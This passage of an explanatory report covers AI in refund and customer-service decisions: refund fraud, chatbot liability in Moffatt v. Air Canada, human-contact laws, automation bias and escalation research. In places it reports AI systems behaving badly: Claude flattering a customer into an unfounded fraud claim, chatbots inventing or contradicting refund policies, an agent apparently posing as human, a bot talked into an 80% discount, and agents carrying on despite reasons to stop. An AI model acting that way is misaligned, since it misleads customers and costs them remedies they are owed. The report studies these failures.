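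The tripling of refunds is hard to interpret because the shop also expanded to New York and London, and the post doesn't report how many refunds customers deserved. Many of the customers were colleagues trying to trick the model for fun, so ordinary shoppers would probably get fewer concessions from it.

### Klarna's return to human agents

The payments company Klarna is a popular example of a firm that replaced its customer service staff with AI and regretted it. Goldman quotes the head of a security company as saying that Klarna changed course in February 2025 after complaints that its chatbot invented answers. Klarna itself described a smaller change. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would provide "VIP" service while AI handled the easy questions.

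Klarna's AI assistant took on more work in the meantime. In its first month, it had handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the company's chats. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to CXM's (2025) report on Klarna's earnings call. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) puts the saving at $60 million.

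Klarna's results for the third quarter of 2026 show 122 million active customers and revenue of $1.009 billion, but the highlights include no customer service figure (Klarna, 2026). The count of 853 agents measures how much work the assistant did. It would be just as high if the assistant had wrongly refused thousands of refunds, as long as those customers did not contact Klarna again.

If a company keeps human staff as a "VIP" service, its most valuable customers could be the ones who reach a person, but which facts are missing from a case depends on what went wrong rather than who the customer is. Someone with a small order and a mislabelled parcel may need a human investigator more than a premium member asking about a payment date.

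### Complaints that customers write with AI

Customers also use AI to write complaints, which can make a good claim harder to recognise. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, draws on the requests for help she receives as an ombudsman columnist for a travel site. The AI-written letters look well researched, with bulleted lists of evidence, but some cite laws that don't exist. Nearly all end with inflated demands, accusations of fraud and a deadline. She says companies often ignore them.

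A cruise passenger bought a $25,000 ring on board and began to regret it after going home. She showed Claude the appraisal, a photograph and her own account of what the salespeople had said. Claude told her that she had overpaid and was the victim of "predatory sales practices", and advised her to dispute the charge with her credit card company. The company put the charge on hold while it investigated.

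Couch-Friedman attributes the fraud finding to how the passenger framed her question. If that is right, Claude was sycophantic towards a customer, and a model could be sycophantic in the same way towards an employee who asks about a suspicious return. Claude also had only one side of the story, so it lacked information as well as judgement.

Couch-Friedman's evidence can't show that AI-written complaints generally fail, because customers whose letters worked have no reason to ask her for help. WSOC-TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) reports on a customer who credits AI with helping her get a refund.

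The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, has seen similar letters. In March 2026 the service's chief operating officer, Marc Harris, said up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted, according to Which?. Which? doesn't give the sample's size or explain how staff identified AI writing, so the figure is rough. Some people sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Harris said checking such material delays decisions for everyone, but that AI can also help people explain themselves, particularly some vulnerable and neurodivergent customers.

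A badly argued claim can still be valid. Even if the warehouse customer's letter cites an imaginary law and demands $5,000, the firm's warehouse still mislabelled the parcel. An employee or AI system that judges the letter by its tone will miss this. It would be better to check the letter's factual claim that the parcel came late.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

Checking is harder when the evidence may be false. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for shopping platforms, including one person who had worked for both. Interviewees described AI-made pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and snapped phone cases. One merchant found that a buyer had used the same altered picture to claim compensation from four shops.

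The interviewees had several ways to test a claim, each with a weakness:

| Check | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more angles or a video | AI-made views of an object often contradict one another | Customers mostly decline to film themselves unpacking |
| Search for earlier copies of the picture | A reused picture | A newly generated picture has no earlier copy |
| Look for an AI tool's watermark | That AI made the picture | Customers can remove the watermark |
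| Ask for the goods back | Whether the customer only wants cash | Some buyers send back a counterfeit |
| Look at the customer's past claims | A pattern of abuse | The history can outweigh the facts of this case |

Merchants often lacked information because they had no picture of the goods before dispatch, especially with fresh food. They also lacked the authority to make customers provide evidence, and platforms sometimes issued refunds before merchants could respond. One platform worker needed a supervisor's agreement to reject suspicious evidence. Another said the platform simply approved most refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan.

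Even when merchants suspected fraud, paying was often cheaper than disputing the claim. One merchant earned about 1 yuan on an order of fruit, far less than the labour cost of reporting a dishonest buyer. Others feared that a bad review would cost them more than several lost sales.

The study doesn't measure how common fraud is. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had dealt with it and interviewed no customers. Some participants admitted that they often couldn't tell a fake picture from a real one. Their rules of thumb could also lead them to reject honest customers' claims. A toy merchant rejected claims of very severe damage because normal use wouldn't cause it, but that rule might well exclude the customer whose shirt arrived ripped in half.

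A hypothetical example shows how much false pictures should change a firm's decisions. Suppose 5% of orders arrive damaged and all those customers send a picture. If 1% of the other customers send a false picture, about 84% of the pictures are genuine. If AI tools raise that 1% to 10%, the genuine share falls to about 34%. With the costs assumed for the warehouse case, the firm should still pay, because 34% is above the 20% threshold. Refusing everyone would be cheaper only if more than about 21% of the other customers sent false pictures. A merchant who earns 1 yuan per order may face quite different costs, but doubt about a picture isn't enough to justify a refusal.

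False evidence is also less of a problem when the question is whether the firm made a mistake. The log can prove or disprove that the warehouse mislabelled a parcel, which no picture from the customer can do, and the customer can't edit the log. A firm that worries about false evidence therefore has an extra reason to check its own records first.

### Even treatment and the missing error rate

View from the Wing argues that, despite the Delta case, AI could eventually do better than the typical reservations agent because it can apply the same rules consistently, remember the whole conversation and work instantly when storms overwhelm call centres. Human agents make the same kinds of mistake. In July 2026 a Virgin Atlantic agent cancelled a reader's confirmed business-class ticket without permission. The airline at first said it couldn't fix the problem, then agreed to pay for a replacement.

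An AI that treated customers equally would improve on the Chicago shops, where clerks were more generous to white testers. But GPT-5 was often inconsistent, changing its decision when Borkakoty and colleagues repeated the same ambiguous return. Consistency also spreads mistakes because, as View from the Wing notes, a bad human agent damages one booking at a time, while a faulty AI process can damage thousands in the same way.

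The available figures on fraud aren't enough to decide how strict a firm should be. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, in which 57% of surveyed merchants said refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year. That figure counts merchants who believe abuse is rising, with or without AI, and doesn't measure how many claims were false.

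Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* quotes an executive at Happy Returns, a returns company, who put fraud at one in ten returns in November 2026. The company sells fraud detection, so it benefits from a high estimate, and even by its estimate nine in ten returns are honest. Its AI system flags suspicious items, but a worker with the product in hand makes the final decision, which isn't possible for merchants who have only a picture.

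Customers who publicise disputes with bots usually want a person. In July 2026 a man in India said he spent 20 minutes with a chatbot over an 820-rupee refund for a wrong order, with no way to reach anyone. His complaint, reported in Hindustan Times' *‘AI won’: Man says chatbot kept him waiting 20 minutes*, was that AI was the only option, not that AI was used at all. The newspaper hadn't verified his account. Wanting human contact doesn't show that people provide better remedies. The Delta passenger reached people and still got nothing, while the Taobao customer with the short refund reached a worker who found the missing 55 yuan.

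A collection of incidents also can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people. If an AI system decides 900,000 complaints a year and gets 1% wrong, while employees decide 100,000 and get 4% wrong, the AI system makes 9,000 mistakes and the employees make 4,000. Most of the angry posts could then be about the AI system, even though its error rate is a quarter of the employees'. The posts could also understate the AI system's errors, because customers who believe an invented policy don't complain. To estimate the real error rate, a firm would have to draw closed cases at random, including refusals that nobody disputed, and check them against records such as the warehouse log.

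## Who answers for the decision in law

A firm that never checks its refusals may still have to defend one before a tribunal. The best-known case about an AI system and a refund arose after a firm published two contradictory statements about the same fare.

### A promise from Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way.

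Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund so, as in the HERMES.md billing dispute, the customer went without the money even though staff knew about the firm's mistake.

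Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

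Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- The firm owes the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The firm's statement is untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The firm made it negligently. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.
- The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot.
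- The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice at the full fare.

The award was $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The decision's breakdown of fares and taxes gives a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20. Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as goodwill. Rivers refused because Moffatt said they had never accepted it and the airline had no evidence that they had.

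#### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, and its decisions don't bind courts in the United States. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The reasoning on damages, for example, looks thin. Damages were supposed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and on Moffatt's evidence they would not have taken the trip. The tribunal instead awarded roughly what the chatbot had promised.

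Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without producing them and giving no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. A firm that produced a clear term might do better, but it would still have to explain why its chatbot contradicted the term.

Hedley expected many similar cases, but no appeal court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a firm must honour a refund its chatbot promised. New York City has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, partly over a chatbot the city considers misleading, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). That suit also covers fees and advertising, and it doesn't seem to have produced a ruling yet.

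### When a promise binds the firm

Misrepresentation law compensates a customer for believing a false statement. Agency law, which governs when one party can commit another, could go further and hold the firm to a promise made on its behalf. It distinguishes actual authority, what a firm has permitted its agent to do, from apparent authority, what the firm's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent may do. A shop that puts someone behind its returns desk may have to pay a refund that person agrees to, even if an internal memo forbade it.

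Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should treat AI service agents the same way. The firm chooses the agent, writes its instructions and puts its brand on the chat window, while the customer can't see what the agent is allowed to offer. This is a proposal, not settled law, and Rivers didn't need it to decide for Moffatt.

Misrepresentation and apparent authority can lead to very different sums. Suppose an AI agent tells the warehouse customer that the firm has approved the $60 refund. The customer pays $9 to post the item back, but the firm returns it and refuses to pay. Under misrepresentation the customer has lost about $9, whereas under apparent authority the firm owes the full $60.

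Under either doctrine, the customer's belief must be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. A court might well doubt that this customer believed the firm had agreed to the price. A customer who asks about an ordinary refund and gets a plain yes has a much better case.

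A warning that the AI system can make mistakes would help the firm, but perhaps not much. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, suggests that a general disclaimer carries less weight when the chatbot works inside the customer's account, answers without qualification and makes human help hard to reach.

Both doctrines protect customers when an AI system has promised them too much. They do little for the warehouse customer, who was refused without being promised anything and so needs an entitlement.

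### Remedies the firm has no discretion to refuse

Some entitlements come from statute, and a returns policy can't remove them. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods sold to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality. A buyer can normally reject faulty goods within 30 days of getting them for a full refund. After that, the shop has one chance to repair or replace them, and if this fails, the buyer can claim a price reduction or return them for a refund.

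The torn shirt in the experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues would fall under these rules if a British shop had sold it. An AI system that refused the return because the shirt wasn't in "original condition" would be making a legal error, even if it had read the policy carefully. It would also be making a legal error if it granted the return but recorded it as a favour, since the firm might later stop granting such favours.

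The item in the warehouse case isn't faulty, but a customer in Britain or the EU who ordered it online may still be entitled to a refund. Buyers there can generally withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason within 14 days of receiving it. If the parcel arrived on day 33, this right lasts until day 47. The customer is then owed the $60 on day 45 whether or not the warehouse made a mistake, and a system that counts only from the purchase date will miss this right.

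#### Payment errors

American payment law shows a different way for an AI system to go wrong. Regulation E covers errors in electronic transfers, such as a debit the customer didn't authorise. The Mondaq article explains that a bank has to follow a set procedure once the customer gives adequate notice, which can be oral, so nobody at the bank has discretion over whether to begin. The bank then generally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime.

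An AI service agent could defeat this right without stating anything false. If a customer types "That transfer was not mine" and the agent replies with sympathetic advice about passwords, the message may never reach the team that handles disputes. Whether the message counted as notice would depend on its content and the bank's procedures.

Regulation Z has stricter requirements for the customer when the dispute is over a credit card billing error. The notice generally has to be in writing, go to an address the lender has designated and arrive within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A chat message may not qualify, so an agent that says it has "opened a dispute" could lead the customer to miss the deadline and lose the remedy.

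#### Who has to prove what

A statute can also determine the outcome when nobody has the facts. California's AB 578, which LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025) lists as passed in October 2025, governs refunds from food delivery apps. According to Contact Center Pipeline, a trade publication, an app can deny a refund only if it has evidence of fraud or can show that the customer was responsible. Refunds must go to the customer's original form of payment, not to in-app credit.

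Under such a rule, missing evidence counts in the customer's favour. In the subscription test, Claude mistakenly treated a missing record as grounds to close the case, which would break the law here. Ng and colleagues found that several models tended to settle complaints with a quick goodwill credit. That would also break the law if the credit replaced a refund the customer was owed.

### Laws that let customers reach a person

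Customers who believe an AI system has misjudged their entitlement usually want to talk to a person. Several legislatures and regulators have responded with a duty to provide one, but that can mean a conversation, a new decision, or access to someone with the power to pay.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover a $60 refund? | What the customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, at large firms | A conversation |
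| New York City, proposed rule | Open for comment until 18 December | Yes, at most firms | A conversation |
| Spain, Ley 10/2025 | In force, with time to adapt | Yes, at large firms and basic services | A conversation, then a supervisor |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Rarely | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | Review by someone who can overturn the decision |

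#### California

AB 1609 applies to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a customer must be able to ask for a person during business hours through a menu, a prompt or ordinary words. The firm must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep total waiting time under an hour. The law starts to apply on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

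The text defines a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support. In June, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, had asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one able to resolve the issue. The final definition doesn't require the power to resolve the issue or grant a remedy, so an employee who read the 30-day policy aloud to the warehouse customer would apparently satisfy it.

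Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail, so a customer like Vecchioni, who waited a month for a written answer, might gain little from the law.

#### New York City

The city's consumer protection department proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes three practices it would ban:

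- failing to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system
- advertising customer service and then sending people round irrelevant menus or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information"
- failing to provide a one-step transfer to a person or, if nobody is available, instructions for reaching one

Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that customers wouldn't have to explain why they wanted to speak to a person. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, with penalties rising from $525 to $3,500 for repeated violations. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, adds that airlines and national banks would be exempt because they come under federal jurisdiction. If so, the rule wouldn't have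 helped the Delta passenger.

This is the only one of the three contact laws that directly regulates what the AI system tells the customer, because it bans erroneous information. "Sofija" might have broken that ban by repeatedly contradicting the shop's published returns policy, but an agent that accurately quoted the 30-day policy when refusing the warehouse customer probably wouldn't break it.

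WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) explains that the proposal would also prevent firms from escaping liability by blaming their technology. That would make Rivers's view of Air Canada's defence a written rule. Firms would have to keep logs of every covered conversation for three years. The logs would make it easier for an inspector to pick refused claims at random, but the inspector would still need the warehouse's records to find out why the parcel was late.

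The rule was still a proposal in late November. Early reports put the hearing and the comment deadline on 19 November, but later ones put both on 18 December.

#### Spain

Spain's Ley 10/2025 covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, and other firms above a certain size, such as those with at least 250 workers. The law lets customers ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot (BOE, 2025). Firms must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which must respond in the same call or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, on the same working day.

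A supervisor is more likely than a frontline employee to have the power to pay, but the article on personal service doesn't require that power. Another article requires customer service to let people obtain any full or partial refund the law entitles them to. The firm still decides whether to offer goodwill remedies.

Two further duties are relevant to missing facts. Firms must ensure that information passes between customer service and their other departments. Nothing in the American rules comes as close to requiring that customer service be connected to the warehouse log. Firms also have the burden of proving that they complied with the law. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a certification company's summary, also lists deadlines of 15 working days for resolving complaints and five for wrongful charges.

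The timetable is less clear. The law's preamble refers to six months to adapt, but Monlex (2026), in guidance for businesses, says the transitional provision allows twelve, until 28 December 2026. If so, firms have a few weeks left.

### Laws that require a fresh decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can make such decisions if, for example, a contract makes them necessary or the person has explicitly consented. But the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, and someone has to consider whether the decision was right.

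The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company might have had to answer for the automated part.

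Under the Court's reasoning, if employees defer to an AI system by approving nearly every refusal it recommends without looking further, the recommendation could count as the decision, even though an employee's name is on the letter. A firm couldn't then avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve each refusal.

However, ordinary refunds are seldom important enough to qualify. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) makes this point with the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. An automated assistant offered to connect her with a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, four times in all. Elliott observes that a growing number of states require human approval for a refusal to cover knee surgery, but not for a dispute over $125.

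A customer could argue that refusing a statutory refund has a legal effect whatever the sum. The counterargument is that a wrongful refusal leaves the right to a refund intact, since the customer can still enforce it in court. The customer's argument would be stronger if the sum were large or the customer badly needed the money.

Colorado's SB 26-189 describes the reviewer more fully. Someone can request review of an automated decision that went against them, and the reviewer must be a trained person who can overturn it. But the law covers only consequential decisions, in areas such as credit, housing and employment. Even there, people disagree about what makes a review meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at an October hearing asked whether to judge a review by its quality and independence or by whether it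 changes the outcome. Counting changed outcomes would be a poor test, because most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm.

#### The EU AI Act and human contact

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't cover ordinary refund decisions. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, disregard its output and stay alert to automation bias. Firms that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. The rules would probably apply to a European welfare office that used AI to decide a case like DiSorbo and colleagues' food stamp example, but they would not apply to a shop that used the same model to refuse the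 torn shirt.

The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cursor's customers might have trusted "Sam" less if they had known it was an AI, but disclosure does not itself entitle anyone to a remedy.

EU law provides for human contact in one sector, financial services sold at a distance. Directive 2023/2673 lets consumers ask for a person when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract. The right applies mainly before the consumer signs, and afterwards only in justified cases. EU law contains no general right to human contact, but a broader right may come from the Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law still in preparation. The European Commission raised the use of chatbots in customer service in its 2025 consultation on the act.

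### Objections on cost and delay

Businesses object that fixed waiting times ignore how customer service works. The first version of AB 1609 gave firms five minutes to connect a customer to a person, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. Legislators later relaxed the limit to 15 minutes or an appointment. This partly answers the objection, but a firm whose systems fail on a busy day will still have thousands of customers asking for a person at once. The final law excuses failures caused by unforeseen events outside the firm's control.

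Others doubt that officials can judge compliance. In a letter in May, CalChamber asked how the state's attorney general would audit a "good faith effort". The final text accepts commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, which protects careful firms but may make poor service hard to punish. In New York, Steven Fulop, who heads a business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. That is a fair question, and the Taobao trials didn't answer it either.

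National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, questions whether human representatives will solve problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. He also warns that compliance costs may raise prices. In support of AB 1609, its sponsor's office argues that automated systems often struggle with situations that need judgement, flexibility or empathy (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). But an employee with all three still can't pay a refund without permission, and may simply take the blame for the refusal.

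An invented example shows why that permission matters. Suppose a firm's AI agent refuses 100 customers who return items on day 45, and the firm was at fault in ten cases. All 100 ask for a person, and each conversation costs the firm $6, or $600 in total. If the employees can see the warehouse log, which records 80% of errors, and have the power to pay, they correct eight of the wrongful refusals. At the earlier figure of $240 for each wrongful refusal, that avoids $1,920 of harm. If the employees can only repeat the policy, the firm spends the same $600, the customers wait in a queue, and all ten wrongful refusals stand.

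A $2 check of the log before each refusal would find the same eight errors for $200, and customers would not have to ask for a person. Neither California's law nor New York's proposal requires such a check. Spain's duty to share information between departments might support one if regulators read it that way.

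## Tests of procedures that keep human judgement

The warehouse customer could use one of these laws to reach a person and still get the same refusal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume reviewers will catch an algorithm's mistakes, whereas most studies find that people follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The usual fixes hadn't solved this. Explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training and instructions to check the system.

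Green adds that a reviewer who can't catch mistakes may do harm, because their presence makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where cooling water drained out through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full.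 They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and headlines attributed the accident to human error.

An employee whose screen shows only an order's dates is in a similar position. If they approve the AI system's refusal, their name goes on the letter, even though someone else decided not to connect the warehouse log.

Green's evidence predates current language models and comes largely from risk scores. Like the bail results, it applies less to an employee who has read the log but fully to a firm that adds a reviewer and changes nothing else. Green would require agencies to show by experiment that people can do the oversight before adopting a system, ideally testing laypeople first and then practitioners. Firms could run the same tests.

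### Four conditions for a real decision

To correct a wrongful refusal, a reviewer needs the facts, including a list of the records the AI system read. They also need time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts combined their own estimates with an AI system's. Without time pressure, they gave their own estimates a weight of 0.57 and the AI system's 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

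The third condition is the power to grant the remedy, which Anthropic's support apparently lacked in the HERMES.md dispute. The fourth is that overruling the AI system carries no penalty, since incentives affect how readily people do it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost stopped people from suspending judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy led them to rely on the AI less and override it more. An employee who hasn't yet seen the log should be able to postpone the decision without losing a bonus.

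A reviewer is likely to leave the refusal in place if any one of the four conditions is missing. If each condition held independently in 80% of cases, all four would hold in about 41%.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to keep AI advice from overriding what an employee knows is to have them record a decision before they see it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing advice and could then revise, a second saw the advice first, and a third received no advice. GPT-4 drafted the advice in December 2025, and Yan edited it so that half was sound and half contained a plausible mistake.

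| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer, sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, people who judged first did about as well as people who got no advice. The difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant, though a sizeable loss is still possible. If the true loss is one point, judging first improves accuracy whenever more than about 6% of the advice is misleading.

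An experiment with doctors gave less support to having people judge first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a customised GPT-4 to help with difficult diagnoses. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, which wasn't a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so there was little to gain from protecting the doctors' first opinions from its influence.

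The two results are compatible if the value of judging first depends on who knows more. An employee who has read the log knows more than an AI system that has seen only the dates, so the employee should decide first. The firm could skip this step for questions that the policy settles.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the answers that doctors had pasted in, even though it had been told to ignore them at first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same tendency. A firm should therefore keep the employee's first decision out of the AI system's prompt.

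### Prompts that force reflection

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Other kinds withhold part of the advice or ask people why it might be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simple explanations, and they gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

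Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), forcing worsened automation bias in some studies.

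Staff opinion is a poor guide to whether a prompt works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating. In a trial summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), doctors believed a debiasing exercise had helped them, but it hadn't improved their diagnoses.

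Employees also can't recover a missing fact by reflecting. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. In the warehouse case, placing a link to the log beside the recommendation would probably help more than adding a prompt to think again, although this is an inference from other tasks.

### When the AI system should hand over

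An AI system can also abstain and pass a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when it should. Let p be the chance that the system's decision is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error, while handing over costs one review. Handing over is cheaper when:

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Suppose the log shows nothing, but the customer says the parcel came late. With the same figures as before, the firm is at fault in about 11% of such cases, so a refusal has an 89% chance of being right. A wrongful refusal costs $240, and a review in which an employee rings the warehouse costs $16. The AI system should therefore refuse without a review only if the chance of being right is above 1 − 16/240, or about 93%. Since 89% is below that threshold, it should hand the case to an employee. If the customer is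 asked and doesn't report a late delivery, a refusal is more than 99% likely to be right and the AI system can refuse.

This rule assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which models junior AI agents that escalate to a senior one, replaces the 1 with the reviewer's chance of being right. An employee who sees only what the AI system saw would also be right 89% of the time. The threshold then drops to about 83%, and the firm shouldn't hand over at all, because it would pay $16 for the same answer.

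DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on hotel bookings, loans, online comments and film ratings. The models differed greatly in caution. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its decision had a 53% chance of being right, while Llama 3.3 70B usually handed over even near-certain decisions. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons.

GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and handing over rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that an error cost four times as much as a review and was allowed to reason for longer. A small Qwen model became almost perfect after training on the cost calculation, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its decision was likely to be. Without that figure, it used its own estimate, which was usually too high. A firm therefore has to measure the model's accuracy rather than rely on the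 model's estimate.

Agents must also notice when there is a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was practically level with it, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%.

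Agents scored lowest, averaging 28%, when the reason to stop was conflicting evidence. A customer's report of a late delivery that the records don't show is such a conflict. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, in 74% of failures the agent had seen it and carried on.

Agents are better at judging when to hand over a case if the reason for the handover is in the customer's own words. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a triage agent that made more than 90% of the handovers it should have, and more than 90% of the handovers it made were warranted. Early handovers may also work better, judging by the Taobao workers who stepped in before an alert.

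*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that an agent should state why it is abstaining, using categories such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. A firm could count the cases in each category to see whether it needs to connect another log, clarify the policy or raise a spending limit.

### Limits and fault checks that the model can't skip

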